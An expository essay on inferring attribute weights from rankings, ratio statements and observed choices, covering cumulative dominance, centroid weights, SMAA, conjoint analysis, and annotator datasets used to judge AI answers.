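Three attributes can be ranked in six ways, and each ranking fits an equal share of the possible weightings, so knowing the ranking narrows them to one sixth. With $n$ attributes, it narrows them to $1/n!$.

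Suppose a person ranks battery life first, camera second and price third, and is considering phones A, B and C. The test is to add up A's advantages in ranked order and look at the running sums.

| | Battery | Camera | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's advantage over B | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Running sum | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A's advantage over C | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Running sum | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

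The running sums against B never fall below zero, so A beats B under every weighting that fits the ranking. To see why, call the running sums $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$. A's total lead is then

$$(w_1 - w_2)\,D_1 + (w_2 - w_3)\,D_2 + w_3\,D_3$$

The ranking guarantees that $w_1 - w_2$, $w_2 - w_3$ and $w_3$ are all zero or more, so the total can't be negative if none of the running sums is negative. At least one sum must also be positive, since the phones would always tie if all the sums were zero. If only some are zero, the phones can still tie for weights at the edge of the set the ranking allows. C passes the test against B with running sums of 0.1, 0 and 0.3, and the two tie only for someone who splits the weight equally between battery and camera and ignores price.

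A's last running sum against C is negative, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which of the two is preferred. A leads by 0.30 if only the battery counts and by 0.05 if battery and camera count equally, but it trails by 0.03 if all three attributes count equally. Every other weighting that fits the ranking is a weighted average of these three. C wins exactly when the battery's weight is below 0.4.

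Kirkwood and Sarin (1985), in *Ranking with Partial Information*, derived conditions for ranking two options when the weights are only partly known, and applied them to materials for containing nuclear waste. Baucells Alibés and colleagues call the running-sum test cumulative dominance, whereas plain dominance requires an option to be at least as good on every attribute.

The table below shows how often each kind of dominance determines which option in a random pair is preferred. The figures follow from a standard result about random walks, assuming that the advantages on different attributes are independent and equally likely to favour either option.

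| Number of attributes | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weightings a ranking leaves | 1 in 6 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 5,040 | 1 in 3,628,800 |
| Pairs settled without a ranking | 25% | 6% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Pairs settled by a ranking | 63% | 49% | 42% | 35% |

A ranking of seven attributes rules out more than 99.9% of weightings but leaves the preferred product undetermined in over half of random pairs. The remaining weightings still range from counting only the first attribute to counting all seven equally. Pairs from real catalogues are probably harder to decide, because a product that is better on one attribute tends to be worse on another, usually price.

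Baucells Alibés and colleagues studied attributes that an option either has or lacks, and found the same pattern, with plain dominance becoming very rare as attributes are added and cumulative dominance staying fairly common. They used this to explain why a crude rule does well in practice. The rule keeps only the options that are best on the most important attribute, and moves to the next attribute only to break ties. Whenever one option cumulatively dominates all the others, the rule is guaranteed to pick a best one.

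### One set of weights to stand for the rest

When a ranking doesn't settle the matter, the analyst can choose one weighting to represent the whole set. Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, introduced a method, SMARTER, that uses the average of all the weightings that fit the ranking. These are the rank-order-centroid weights:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\frac{1}{j}$$

For three attributes, the weights are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18, or about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. With these weights, A scores 0.17 higher than B and 0.11 higher than C.

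*Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (Barron and Barrett, 1996) compared three published formulas for turning a ranking into weights. All three were surprisingly good at finding the best option, and centroid weights were the most accurate. *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information* (Sarabando and Dias, 2009) ran a larger simulation covering 5 to 15 attributes and 5 to 50 options, with 5,000 random problems of each size. The rules used only the order of each problem's "true" weights, and the hit rate is how often a rule picked the best option under those weights.

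| Rule for choosing an option | Average hit rate |
|---|---|
| Highest value under the centroid weights | 81.5% |
| Best worst-case value | 67.0% |
| Smallest possible loss against any other option | 64.2% |
| Highest midpoint between worst and best value | 62.7% |

Keeping the top two options under the centroid weights retained the best one in about 90% of cases, and keeping the top three did so in about 95%. A ranking of the attributes may therefore be enough to draw up a shortlist.

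The simulation favored the centroid, however, because Sarabando and Dias drew the true weights evenly from all those that fit the ranking, and the centroid is the average of that set. If people's actual weights cluster elsewhere, another formula could do better. Centroid weights are also steep, giving the first of three attributes more than twice the weight of the second. A more recent comparison, *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, found that a flatter formula called sum reciprocal, which gives about 0.52, 0.30 and 0.17, was more robust.

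In *Preference Programming*, a review of methods for incomplete preferences, Salo and Hämäläinen object to the whole approach because SMARTER turns a person's ranking into exact weights that no longer show how much the person left open. In the phone example, leads of 0.17 and 0.11 look like the same kind of result, but one holds for everybody with this ranking and the other depends on weights the person never gave.

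### Ratios, ranges and random weights

People can often say a little more about the importance of attributes than their order. *Preference Assessment by Imprecise Ratio Statements* (Salo and Hämäläinen, 1992) lets them give a range for the relative importance of two attributes, for instance that one counts between half and twice as much as the other. Each end of the range is a linear inequality on the weights, like each step in a ranking. A computer can then find one option's smallest and largest possible lead over another by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a weighted sum under such inequalities.

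One statement of this kind settles the choice between A and C. If the person says that battery life counts at least one and a half times as much as the camera, the battery's weight must be at least 3/7, or about 0.43. C would win only if that weight were below 0.4, so A is better under every remaining weighting. An analyst can also work backwards to find which question to ask. Here the choice depends only on whether the battery's weight could be below 0.4, so exact weights for all three attributes are unnecessary.

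A statement such as "cost is among my three most important attributes" is easy to make and rules out many weightings. But the remaining weightings may not form a convex set, in which case one linear program is not enough. Salo and Hämäläinen's review describes a method that accepts such statements.

The person may also prefer to stop answering questions. Choosing A over C can lose at most 0.03, while choosing C could lose 0.30. Keeping the possible loss small had a mediocre hit rate as a rule in Sarabando and Dias's simulation, but unlike the centroid weights, it shows the person how much they could lose by not answering another question. Sarabando and Dias also suggest treating an option as good enough if it can't lose by more than 0.1. In their simulation, only 17% to 44% of problems, depending on their size, produced one or two such options, but in those problems the best option was among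 them more than 90% of the time.

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) draws weights at random from the admissible set and counts how often each option wins. For a ranking of three attributes, the analyst draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, say 0.20 and 0.75. These cut the line from 0 to 1 into pieces of 0.20, 0.55 and 0.25, which are assigned from largest to smallest in order of rank, giving weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20. Under these weights A leads C by 0.075. Over many draws, A would win 96% of the time, because the battery's weight is below 0.4 in only 4% of the set.

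That 96% is more informative than "undecided" or a lead of 0.11. But it is a share of weightings, and it is a probability only if all the weightings in the set are equally likely. Weightings that put battery only slightly ahead fall in the other 4%, and people with such weightings may be common.

### Weights inferred from a few choices

Many people find it difficult to judge attributes in the abstract, as ranking and ratio statements require. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, ask only for comparisons between a few options that the person knows well. Their method, which began what is now called robust ordinal regression, keeps every way of valuing the options that agrees with those comparisons.

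For example, suppose the person prefers phone D to phone E, where D's battery score is 0.2 higher, its camera score is 0.3 lower and the price is the same. With a weighted sum, the choice implies that $0.2\,w_1 \ge 0.3\,w_2$, so the battery's weight is at least 1.5 times the camera's. The same bound settled the choice between A and C, and the person didn't have to think about weights to provide it.

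Greco and colleagues let the value of each attribute rise along any curve, instead of assuming a weighted sum of the scores. An extra hour of battery life may then be worth a lot on a phone with a poor battery and almost nothing on one with a good battery. This is more realistic, but we learn less from each comparison. Choosing D would show how much the person values that particular step in battery life, but the result would not automatically carry over to A and C.

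Option A is *necessarily* preferred to option C if it is at least as good under every remaining value function, and *possibly* preferred if it is at least as good under at least one. Two linear programs check these conditions by finding A's smallest and largest lead over C. Before the person has compared any options, A is necessarily preferred only to options that it matches or beats on every attribute. Each comparison that this dominance doesn't already imply adds necessary preferences and removes some possible ones, so the person can see the conclusions become more definite and object to any that look wrong.

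The answers may also contradict one another. If one choice implies that the battery counts at least 1.5 times as much as the camera and another implies at most 1.2 times, no weighting fits both, so the admissible set is empty. Greco and colleagues list several possible causes: the person made a mistake, their preferences changed, they had an attribute in mind that isn't on the list, or their preferences can't be expressed as a sum of separate values for each attribute. The analyst can allow a limited total error, or search for the smallest groups of comparisons whose removal would make the rest consistent and let the person choose which group to withdraw.

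In their review, Salo and Hämäläinen note that an automatic search for the fewest statements to withdraw may remove the ones the person is surest of. They describe an alternative: showing people what their earlier answers imply before they give the next one. Someone who has said that battery counts at least twice as much as camera, and camera at least twice as much as price, would see that battery must count at least four times as much as price. This keeps the answers consistent, but a person who goes along with the displayed limits may be building on an early mistake.

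### A ranking inside a belief

All of these methods sort weightings into possible and impossible. A Bayesian learner can use the same information by multiplying its belief by one for weightings that fit the ranking and by zero for the rest:

$$b'(w) \propto b(w)\cdot \mathbf{1}\,[\,w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n\,]$$

If all weightings were equally likely beforehand, all those that fit the ranking are equally likely afterwards. The learner's average weights are then the centroid weights, and the random draws in SMAA are samples from its belief. A Bayesian learner can also start with an uneven prior. If most people with this ranking are known to weight the attributes almost equally, and the prior reflects that, the chance that A is the better phone will be well below 96%.

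If the learner multiplies the probability of every weighting that contradicts the ranking by zero, and the person ranked battery first by mistake, no number of later choices can bring their true weights back. A safer learner allows a small probability that the ranking is wrong. Suppose it assumes that people rank three attributes correctly 90% of the time and otherwise give one of the five wrong orders at random. The learner then multiplies the probability of each weighting in the stated order by 0.9 and of every other weighting by 0.02, which favours the stated order by 45 to one. If each later choice is twice as likely under the person's true weights, six of them are enough to overturn a mistaken ranking. However, this learner can no longer be certain that A beats B.

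### Weight bounds and judgements of AI answers

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, November 2026) applies admissible weight sets to the evaluation of AI answers. Evaluators commonly score two answers on several criteria and declare a winner even when the criteria conflict and nobody has said how to trade them off, and AI judges often do the same. Pan and colleagues instead compute the smallest and largest lead that one answer could have over the other under the admissible weights. They declare a winner only if both leads have the same sign, and otherwise leave the pair undecided.

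Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI systems on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and safety, and also picked an overall winner. Plain dominance, which requires the winner to be at least as good on all four criteria and better on at least one, decided 78.0% of the 30,425 test comparisons. Requiring every criterion's weight to be between 0.20 and 0.40 raised the share to 80.5%.

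The gain was small because these bounds settle only one new kind of case. If three criteria favour one answer and the fourth favours the other, the three have a combined weight of at least 0.6 and the fourth has at most 0.4, so the majority wins. If two favour one answer, one favours the other and the fourth is tied, the two could have a combined weight of only 0.4 and the one could also have 0.4, so the comparison stays undecided.

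Pan and colleagues also tried a less cautious rule, which gives all the criteria equal weight and declares a winner whenever one answer is ahead on balance. It decided 87.8% of the comparisons. In every comparison that it decided and the bounded rule did not, the criteria split two against one. The table counts a decision as an error if it contradicts the person's own overall choice, and leaves out pairs that the person called a tie.

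| How the criteria split | Decisions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criterion favours the loser | 22,437 | 196 | 0.9% |
| Three against one | 723 | 28 | 3.9% |
| Two against one, with one tied | 2,002 | 263 | 13.1% |

The bounds therefore separated the cases sensibly. The cases they settled were riskier than those of plain dominance but much safer than those they left open. The error rate for the whole bounded rule was still only 1.0%, but that average over all decisions hides the difference in risk.

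A variant raised the maximum weight on trust and safety to 0.55 and lowered the minimum for every criterion to 0.10. It left the pair undecided when safety was the only criterion against the majority. Subtracting one set of results from the other shows that the majority was wrong in 14 of 225 such cases (6.2%), compared with 14 of 498 (2.8%) when the only criterion against it was a different one. Some people seem to give safety more weight than the other criteria, although 14 errors is a small sample.

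The researchers set these bounds themselves and applied them to everyone. In a second test, Pan and colleagues followed Greco and colleagues and inferred a separate set of possible weights for each person from that person's choices. They used MultiPref, in which four people judge each pair of AI answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. For each of 80 people, they took a few early comparisons in which the criteria conflicted and turned each choice into an inequality on that person's weights. They then applied the resulting sets to 4,847 later judgements. If no weighting fitted someone's choices, they used plain dominance for that person instead.

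| Comparisons per person, at most | Decisions added to plain dominance | Errors on the added decisions | People whose choices no weighting fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 5 of 61 (8.2%) | 0 |
| 2 | 92 | 12 of 89 (13.5%) | 1 |
| 4 | 110 | 16 of 106 (15.1%) | 2 |
| 8 | 98 | 16 of 95 (16.8%) | 4 |

In the main setting, with up to four comparisons, the inferred weights raised the share of decided pairs by 2.3 percentage points. An error rate of 15.1% is far better than the 50% of a coin toss, but plain dominance had an error rate of 0.7% on the same people. The sample is also small, and even if the 106 decisions were independent, the true error rate could be from about 9% to 23%.

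More comparisons did not make the added decisions more reliable, and with eight the method decided fewer pairs than with four. Occasional careless choices could explain this, because the method treats every choice as a firm inequality, so a single slip can exclude the person's true weights. A learner that allowed for noise could have discounted the slip. The three broad criteria may also miss part of what people were choosing on, which no amount of data about the weights would fix.

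In MultiPref, differences in how people scored the answers were a larger source of error than the weights. Pan and colleagues kept the plain dominance rule but replaced each person's scores on the three criteria with the average scores of the other three people who judged the same pair. On the 2,707 judgements that both versions decided, disagreement with the person's overall choice rose from 0.6% to 28.8%. Some of that gap may arise because people adjust their scores to fit the answer they already prefer, which would make their own scores look more accurate than they are. But a dominance test takes the scores as given, so an answer that wins under every weighting can still be the wrong one for someone who would have scored the answers differently.

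## Combining stated importance with observed choices

Pan and colleagues inferred each person's weights from choices, without asking how much each criterion mattered. Market researchers often use both sources in hybrid conjoint analysis, where they ask people how important each attribute is, then correct the answers with a few judgements of whole products. In ordinary conjoint analysis, they work out what each attribute is worth to someone using only that person's ratings or choices of whole products.

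Researchers added the direct questions because whole products become hard to judge as the number of attributes grows. In their 1990 review, *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing*, Green and Srinivasan report that the average commercial study in the early 1980s had people rate 16 products with eight attributes, each with three levels (such as three prices). Estimating a separate value for every level takes 17 numbers, so 16 ratings can't determine them all. More ratings don't fully solve this, because people who face too many attributes take shortcuts that distort the results. Green and Srinivasan recommend using only whole-product ratings for up to about six attributes, and direct questions, alone or combined with whole-product ratings, for ten or more.

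### From ratings to a score

The direct questions have two parts. People rate each level of an attribute from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best, assuming that everything else is equal. They then divide 100 points among the attributes according to importance. The researcher multiplies each rating, as a fraction of 10, by the attribute's points. The result is the level's part-worth, meaning its contribution to the value of the whole product. Suppose someone answers as follows about phones:

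| Attribute | Levels | Ratings | Points | Part-worths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 12, 18, 24 hours | 0, 6, 10 | 50 | 0, 30, 50 |
| Camera | Basic, good, excellent | 0, 7, 10 | 20 | 0, 14, 20 |
| Price | $600, $450, $300 | 0, 5, 10 | 30 | 0, 15, 30 |

A phone's score is the sum of its part-worths. Phone F, with a 24-hour battery, a good camera and a price of $600, scores 50 + 14 + 0 = 64. Phone G, with an 18-hour battery, an excellent camera and a price of $300, scores 30 + 20 + 30 = 80. This person's predicted choice is G.

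Market researchers call this self-explication. It is cheap, works with long lists of attributes, and can be done in one phone call. But the score is calculated directly from people's answers, so it includes any mistakes they make about importance.

### What goes wrong when people state importance

An importance rating should depend on how much the attribute varies among the options. In the table, 30 points for price cover a difference of $300, so each dollar is worth 0.1 points. If the phones cost between $440 and $460, price should get far fewer points. But someone who answers from a general feeling that price matters might give it 30 again, making each dollar worth 1.5 points, 15 times as much. Green and Srinivasan explain that people may be thinking of the range among products they know, which can differ from the range in the study. In 1988, Srinivasan addressed this by defining importance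 as the value of moving from an attribute's worst level to its best.

Chris Goglia compared stated and inferred weights in the conference proceedings of Sawtooth Software (2003), which makes conjoint software. He asked members of an online panel to divide 100 points among the attributes of home computers, and also inferred the attributes' weights from choices. The two methods gave substantially different weights to brand, but people's ratings of individual brands closely matched the values inferred from their choices. They apparently knew which brands they liked, but not how much brand mattered relative to the other attributes.

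When people rate each attribute's importance separately, they can say that everything is important. Bryan Orme, in the same proceedings, describes people who use only a few values on the scale, and others who rate everything high or everything low. Asking people to divide 100 points among the attributes forces a trade-off, but this gets difficult with a dozen attributes.

*Adaptive Self-Explication of Multi-attribute Preferences* (Srinivasan and Netzer, 2007) asks people to divide a fixed number of points between two attributes at a time. The computer chooses each pair to learn as much as possible from the answer. A later version starts with a ranking of all the attributes. Suppose someone divides 100 points 60 to 40 between battery and camera, and 50 to 50 between camera and price. These answers imply that battery counts 1.5 times as much as price. If the same person divides the points 70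 to 30 between battery and price, the ratio is 2.3. Such mismatches show how precise the stated weights are, and the method reports an approximate standard error for each weight.

Importance ratings can double count a concern when attributes overlap. Someone who cares about fuel costs may rate both "gas mileage" and "economy" as important. If they give 8 out of 10 to each of these and 8 to safety, fuel costs get two thirds of the total weight, although the person probably cares about them as much as safety. Green and Srinivasan expect less double counting when people judge whole cars, because they can see that the two attributes overlap. Basu and colleagues' list of driving features had a similar overlap, but it spread one concern across several possible answers instead of counting it twice.

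People may also misreport what they care about. MBA students ranked salary sixth among the factors in choosing a job when a researcher asked them directly, but conjoint analysis ranked it first. They can also space their ratings of an attribute's levels too evenly. Someone who gives 0 to a car that gets 20 miles per gallon and 10 to one that gets 40 may give 5 to one that gets 30 just because it is in the middle.

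Weights from conjoint analysis are also imperfect. Green and Srinivasan describe experiments in which adding two intermediate prices raised the apparent importance of price by seven percentage points, even though the highest and lowest prices stayed the same. In more than 30 studies that checked the reliability of conjoint results, for example by measuring the same people again, the median correlation was about 0.75. A gap between stated and inferred weights can therefore come from errors in both.

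### Correcting the score with whole products

Green, Goldberg and Montemayor proposed the hybrid model in 1981. After the direct questions, each person rates only about three to nine whole products, drawn from a master set of 64 to 81. That is too few to estimate one person's part-worths, so the model pools the ratings of everyone in a market segment. In its basic form, it is a regression:

$$Y = a + b\,U + \sum_{j}\sum_{l} v_{jl}\,x_{jl}$$

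$Y$ is a person's rating of a whole product, and $U$ is the product's score from that person's own direct answers. The variable $x_{jl}$ is 1 if the product has level $l$ of attribute $j$ and 0 otherwise. The regression estimates the constants $a$ and $b$, which convert $U$ to the scale of the ratings, and the adjustments $v_{jl}$, which correct each level's part-worth. If 300 people each rate nine products from a set of 81, each product gets about 33 ratings, enough to estimate the adjustments.

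Suppose the regression gives $a = 10$ and $b = 0.5$, with adjustments of 10 points for a price of $450, 20 points for $300 and no others. Phone F's predicted rating is then 10 + 32 = 42, and phone G's is 10 + 40 + 20 = 70. For the person in the table, the difference between the worst and best battery is now worth 25 points, while the same difference is worth 10 points for the camera and 15 + 20 = 35 points for price. Price's share of the total weight has risen from 30% to 50% because people in this segment reacted to prices more strongly than they said they would.

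The drawback is that everyone in the segment gets the same adjustment. Someone who gave price no points because they don't care about it would still get 20 points for the lowest price, which makes price 29% of their total weight. The model keeps the differences between people's answers but corrects only the errors they share.

Richard Johnson's adaptive conjoint analysis, which Sawtooth Software sells, corrects each person's weights separately. A computer asks a short version of the direct questions to identify the attributes that matter most to the person. It then shows pairs of partly described products and asks how strongly the person prefers one to the other. After each answer, it updates the part-worths and picks the next pair that should provide the most information. Basu and colleagues' driving system worked in a similar way three decades later, but it did not begin with the person's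 own account of what matters.

Green and Srinivasan object that comparing pairs uses people's time inefficiently. Ranking eight products, for example, implies the answers to 28 comparisons.

### Stated weights as a starting belief

A Bayesian learner can combine the two sources in a more general way by using the stated weights as its starting belief and updating it with each choice. *A unified approach to conjoint analysis models* (Marshall and Bradlow, 2002) showed that standard conjoint models are special cases of this approach. In its framework, one source of data sets the starting belief about the part-worths, and judgements of whole products, such as ratings, rankings, choices or points divided among products, update it. *Bayesian Prediction in Hybrid Conjoint Analysis* (Ter Hofstede, Kim and Wedel, 2002) applied Bayesian methods to hybrid conjoint analysis.

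If both estimates of a weight have roughly bell-shaped errors, the combined estimate is an average in which each counts in proportion to its precision, or one over its squared standard error:

$$\hat w = \frac{w_s/\sigma_s^2 + w_c/\sigma_c^2}{1/\sigma_s^2 + 1/\sigma_c^2}$$

Here $w_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the stated weight and its standard error, and $w_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the weight inferred from choices and its standard error. Suppose someone's stated weight on price is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.10, and the weight inferred from their choices is 0.50.

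| Standard error of the choice-based weight | Precision: stated | Precision: choice-based | Combined weight | Combined standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100 | 25 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 400 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

In the first row, the choices provide little information and the estimate stays near the stated weight, while in the second, the choices mostly determine the estimate. Shrinking the standard error from 0.20 to 0.05 takes about 16 times as many choices of the same quality, so stated weights are most useful when people answer only a few questions.

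The standard error of the stated weight is hard to choose. People can give consistent answers that are wrong, as the MBA students may have done about salary. Asking them about salary ten times would shrink the standard error without making their answer more accurate. The formula would then rely too heavily on the stated weight, and the combined estimate's standard error would be too small. It is better to base the standard error of the stated weight on the typical gap between stated weights and the weights implied by people's choices. If that gap is 0.20, the second row's estimate becomes 0.49, and the stated weight has little effect on it.

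Abi Nader and colleagues' driving system uses similar arithmetic to combine a driver's remark with a nudge to the steering wheel.

### Whether the combination predicts better

Researchers usually test these methods by setting aside some of a person's choices or ratings and predicting them from the rest. Green and Srinivasan found seven comparisons of hybrids with the alternatives, three of them in Green's own 1984 review. The hybrid predicted better than direct questions alone in six of the seven, but ratings of whole products predicted better than the hybrid in five. This suggests hybrids were a compromise for cases in which people could not rate enough whole products.

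In two studies, adaptive conjoint analysis predicted slightly less well than ratings of whole products and took longer. In a third, direct questions alone did better than it and took less time.

*The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice* (1993) provides the best evidence for combining measures. Models that used several kinds of answer consistently predicted better than models that used one. Adaptive conjoint analysis beat ratings of whole products when people had no warm-up tasks, but the difference disappeared when the researchers added the stated weights to those ratings. The most accurate method combined stated weights, paired comparisons and ratings of whole products.

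Other studies found that having people judge whole products did not improve on predictions from direct questions alone. Sattler and Hensel-Börner (2007), in *A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches*, note that studies often fail to find the expected advantage of conjoint analysis, which takes more time and money. In one study they cite, Srinivasan and Park (1997) used direct questions to find each person's most important attributes, then had the person judge whole products that varied only on those. The direct questions alone predicted slightly better than the combination, though the difference was not statistically significant.

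Better direct questions may widen that gap. Srinivasan and Netzer tested their paired questions on digital cameras with 12 attributes. Their method correctly predicted 35% to 52% more top choices than adaptive conjoint analysis, the usual direct questions and another adaptive method. These gains are relative, so if a rival method got 40% right, theirs would get 54% to 61%. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Complex Products* (2007), Park, Ding and Rao also improved on the usual direct questions, using a web-based method built around upgrading a product. Both results suggest that much of the weakness of stated importance comes from how researchers ask about it.

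A study of US Navy sailors by Amanda Kraus, Diana Lien and Bryan Orme, also in the 2003 proceedings, reports the most complete numbers. The 1,519 sailors were close to deciding whether to reenlist. They rated the levels of 13 attributes of Navy life, such as pay, promotion and housing, and said how important it was to get the best level of each instead of the worst, as Srinivasan had recommended. They then made 15 choices among packages that showed four of the attributes, and nine choices among packages that showed eleven, with the option not to reenlist. The researchers set aside three of those nine choices and predicted them in several ways.

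| Method | Choices predicted correctly | Average error in predicted shares, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only, with weights for each sailor | 65% | 1.7 |
| Stated and choice-based weights combined | 63% | 2.7 |
| Stated weights only | 60% | 3.3 |
| Choices, with the stated order of levels as a fixed limit | 59% | 5.8 |
| Choices only, with weights for each group of similar sailors | 58% | 2.3 |
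| Choices only, with the same weights for everyone | 51% | 2.5 |

Stated weights alone predicted individuals better than choice models that ignored some or all of the differences between sailors. Only the model that estimated separate weights for each sailor with a hierarchical Bayesian method did better. Such methods fill the gaps in one person's answers using everyone else's, and they became practical for market research only in the 1990s. They now serve part of the purpose that stated weights served in the early hybrids, which may be one reason why gains from hybrids are harder to find in later studies.

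The combined model gave the stated weights less than 10% of the influence. In Sawtooth Software's experience, adaptive conjoint analysis usually gives them about half. The comparison slightly favored the choices-only model, which used six of the choices among fuller packages to refine its estimates of the weights. The combined model used those six choices only to balance two sets of weights it had already fixed. This difference may account for some of the two-point gap.

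Using the stated order of levels as a fixed limit gave by far the worst predictions of overall shares. If a sailor rated one promotion schedule above another by mistake, no choice could reverse that order, much as a mistaken ranking can permanently exclude someone's true weights. But another paper in the same proceedings found that such limits worked well, and Green and Srinivasan describe a 1983 study in which limits significantly improved predictions. The 1983 study used limits that nearly everyone would accept, for example that a bank with lower costs is better, other things being equal, so they did not depend on anyone's rating being right.

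The choice of test matters too. The three choices that the researchers set aside for testing had the same format as some of the training choices, which probably favoured the choice-based methods. The paper doesn't check the predictions against the sailors' real decisions. *Individualized Hybrid Models for Conjoint Analysis*, which compared four hybrids in a commercial study with 15 attributes, stresses that the ranking of the models may depend heavily on their intended use. A company forecasting market share can tolerate errors about individuals if they cancel out, but a robot or an assistant that serves one person can't.

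The direct questions may also have helped the choices-only model. Every sailor rated all 13 attributes before making any choices, and the researchers thought this probably helped the sailors work out what they wanted and answer the harder questions more consistently. The researchers had no group that skipped the ratings, so they could not measure the effect. Basu and colleagues saw a similar gain in consistency in their driving pilot and could not isolate its cause either.

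## Asking annotators which quality decided between two AI answers

Developers of language models also combine choices with direct questions. They pay annotators to compare pairs of AI answers, then use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores new answers as a person would. An annotator who prefers one explanation of Schrödinger's cat may like its accuracy, its length or its plain wording. A reward model trained only on the choices may learn to reward length, so several datasets record more than which answer the annotator preferred.

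### Judgements, ratings and written reasons

MultiPref, the dataset that Pan and colleagues used to infer people's weights, has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four people judged each pair. They compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, said which was better overall and whether it was clearly or only slightly better, and wrote justifications. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 189 people took part, while *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports 227. Like Peng and colleagues' questions about mushrooms, MultiPref's questions show which option a person finds better on each quality, but not how much each quality matters to them.

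Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, instead asked people how important different qualities were to their choice. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries filled in a survey about what they wanted from AI, then talked to language models on topics they picked. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants scored every answer on a slider, and the conversation continued with the model they had scored highest. Afterwards they rated how well that model had done on each quality. They also rated statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written" from "very unimportant" to "very important".

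This comes close to a feature query, but people can call every quality important, and the ratings did bunch near the top of the scale. A person may also truthfully rate good writing as important when all four answers were well written, even though it can't have decided the choice. Participants scored every answer, so researchers can check these stated reasons against what people rewarded.

In the third form, annotators write down their reasons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators judged each pair of answers. They first rated both answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which answer was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. They could reject both answers as invalid, but they could not call a tie because the researchers wanted them to look closely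 at small differences.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used much the same procedure on more than 40,000 pairs, including questions about science and computer code and questions in 13 languages other than English. Annotators had to keep their justifications to one or two sentences. They also had to avoid vague statements and phrases such as "I think that", so the justifications read more like assessments than accounts of what the annotators were thinking.

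### What the written reasons mention

Both HelpSteer papers counted how often justifications mention each quality. One method looks for keywords, so "accurate" or "missing" counts as a mention of correctness. For HelpSteer2, the researchers also used a language model to label whether each justification discussed the quality. The table uses the 2025 paper's keyword counts for both datasets.

| Quality | HelpSteer2, keywords | HelpSteer2, language model | HelpSteer3, keywords |
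|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 67.7% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 66.5% | 30.3% | 49.5% |
| Verbosity | 46.5% | 23.6% | 31.2% |
| Helpfulness | 39.2% | 77.5% | 16.5% |
| Complexity | 17.1% | 8.0% | 9.2% |

The lower figures for HelpSteer3 don't show that people cared less about correctness. Its justifications averaged 215 characters, against 483 in HelpSteer2, so annotators had less room to mention any quality. Omitting a quality from a short justification is weak evidence that it didn't matter, which would be a problem for a learner that treats omissions the way Peng and colleagues' does.

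The percentages are also shaky. Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe the keyword count as precise but likely to miss many mentions, yet it found coherence more than twice as often as the language model did. Its keywords for coherence include "clear" and "list", which can easily appear in a remark about something else, such as an item missing from a list. In the 2024 paper's own keyword count, correctness came to only 12.9% for the same dataset. The order is more dependable. In HelpSteer2, correctness ranks above coherence, coherence above verbosity, and complexity last in both columns of the table.

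Instructions affect which qualities annotators mention. Under the code guidelines, annotators had to check whether the code had enough comments, and 38.0% of justifications for code comparisons mentioned verbosity, compared with 31.3% for general questions.

This matters for another HelpSteer2 result. Earlier research had found that style and agreement with the user substantially influence people's judgements of AI answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had the language model look for these reasons in the justifications, and 5.9% mentioned style, such as an answer being engaging or friendly. Another 1.4% mentioned similarity to the user, but most of these said that the answer matched the prompt's writing style. Only 0.3%, about 20 of 6,618, mentioned agreement with a view the user had stated.

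The researchers concluded that their guidelines had worked. These told annotators to rank answers by how well they followed instructions, then by correctness, formatting and clarity, so people may really have set tone and flattery aside. But the guidelines also told annotators which reasons would be acceptable. Someone won over by a friendly tone may not have noticed, or may have noticed and written about clarity instead. Either way, annotators would rarely mention tone or flattery, so we can't tell from their justifications whether these qualities affected their choices.

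In the same dataset, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that people favoured what they had read last. If order was the cause, annotators would not have reported it as a reason. The 1.4% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts stated a view, since an answer can't agree with a user who hasn't expressed one.

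### Whether the qualities explain the verdict

MultiPref allows a different check, because each person gave both an overall verdict and a judgement on each quality. In the test described earlier, Pan and colleagues found that people's verdicts contradicted their own quality judgements 0.6% of the time. This rose to 28.8% when the researchers replaced each person's quality judgements with the average of the other three annotators' judgements.

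Averaging did not cause the gap, because the error rate across 2,175 verdicts was still 29.4 percentage points higher with a single other annotator's judgements than with the person's own. People's own judgements predicted their verdicts better than other people's did for 73 of the 80 annotators, and equally well for the other seven.

The swap shows that a panel's scores for truthfulness and helpfulness won't reliably explain why a particular person chose an answer. But the 28.8% mixes disagreement about the reasons for a choice with disagreement about which answer was better. Another annotator may prefer the opposite answer and judge the qualities accordingly. A useful baseline would be how often the other annotators' overall verdicts contradict the person's on the same pairs.

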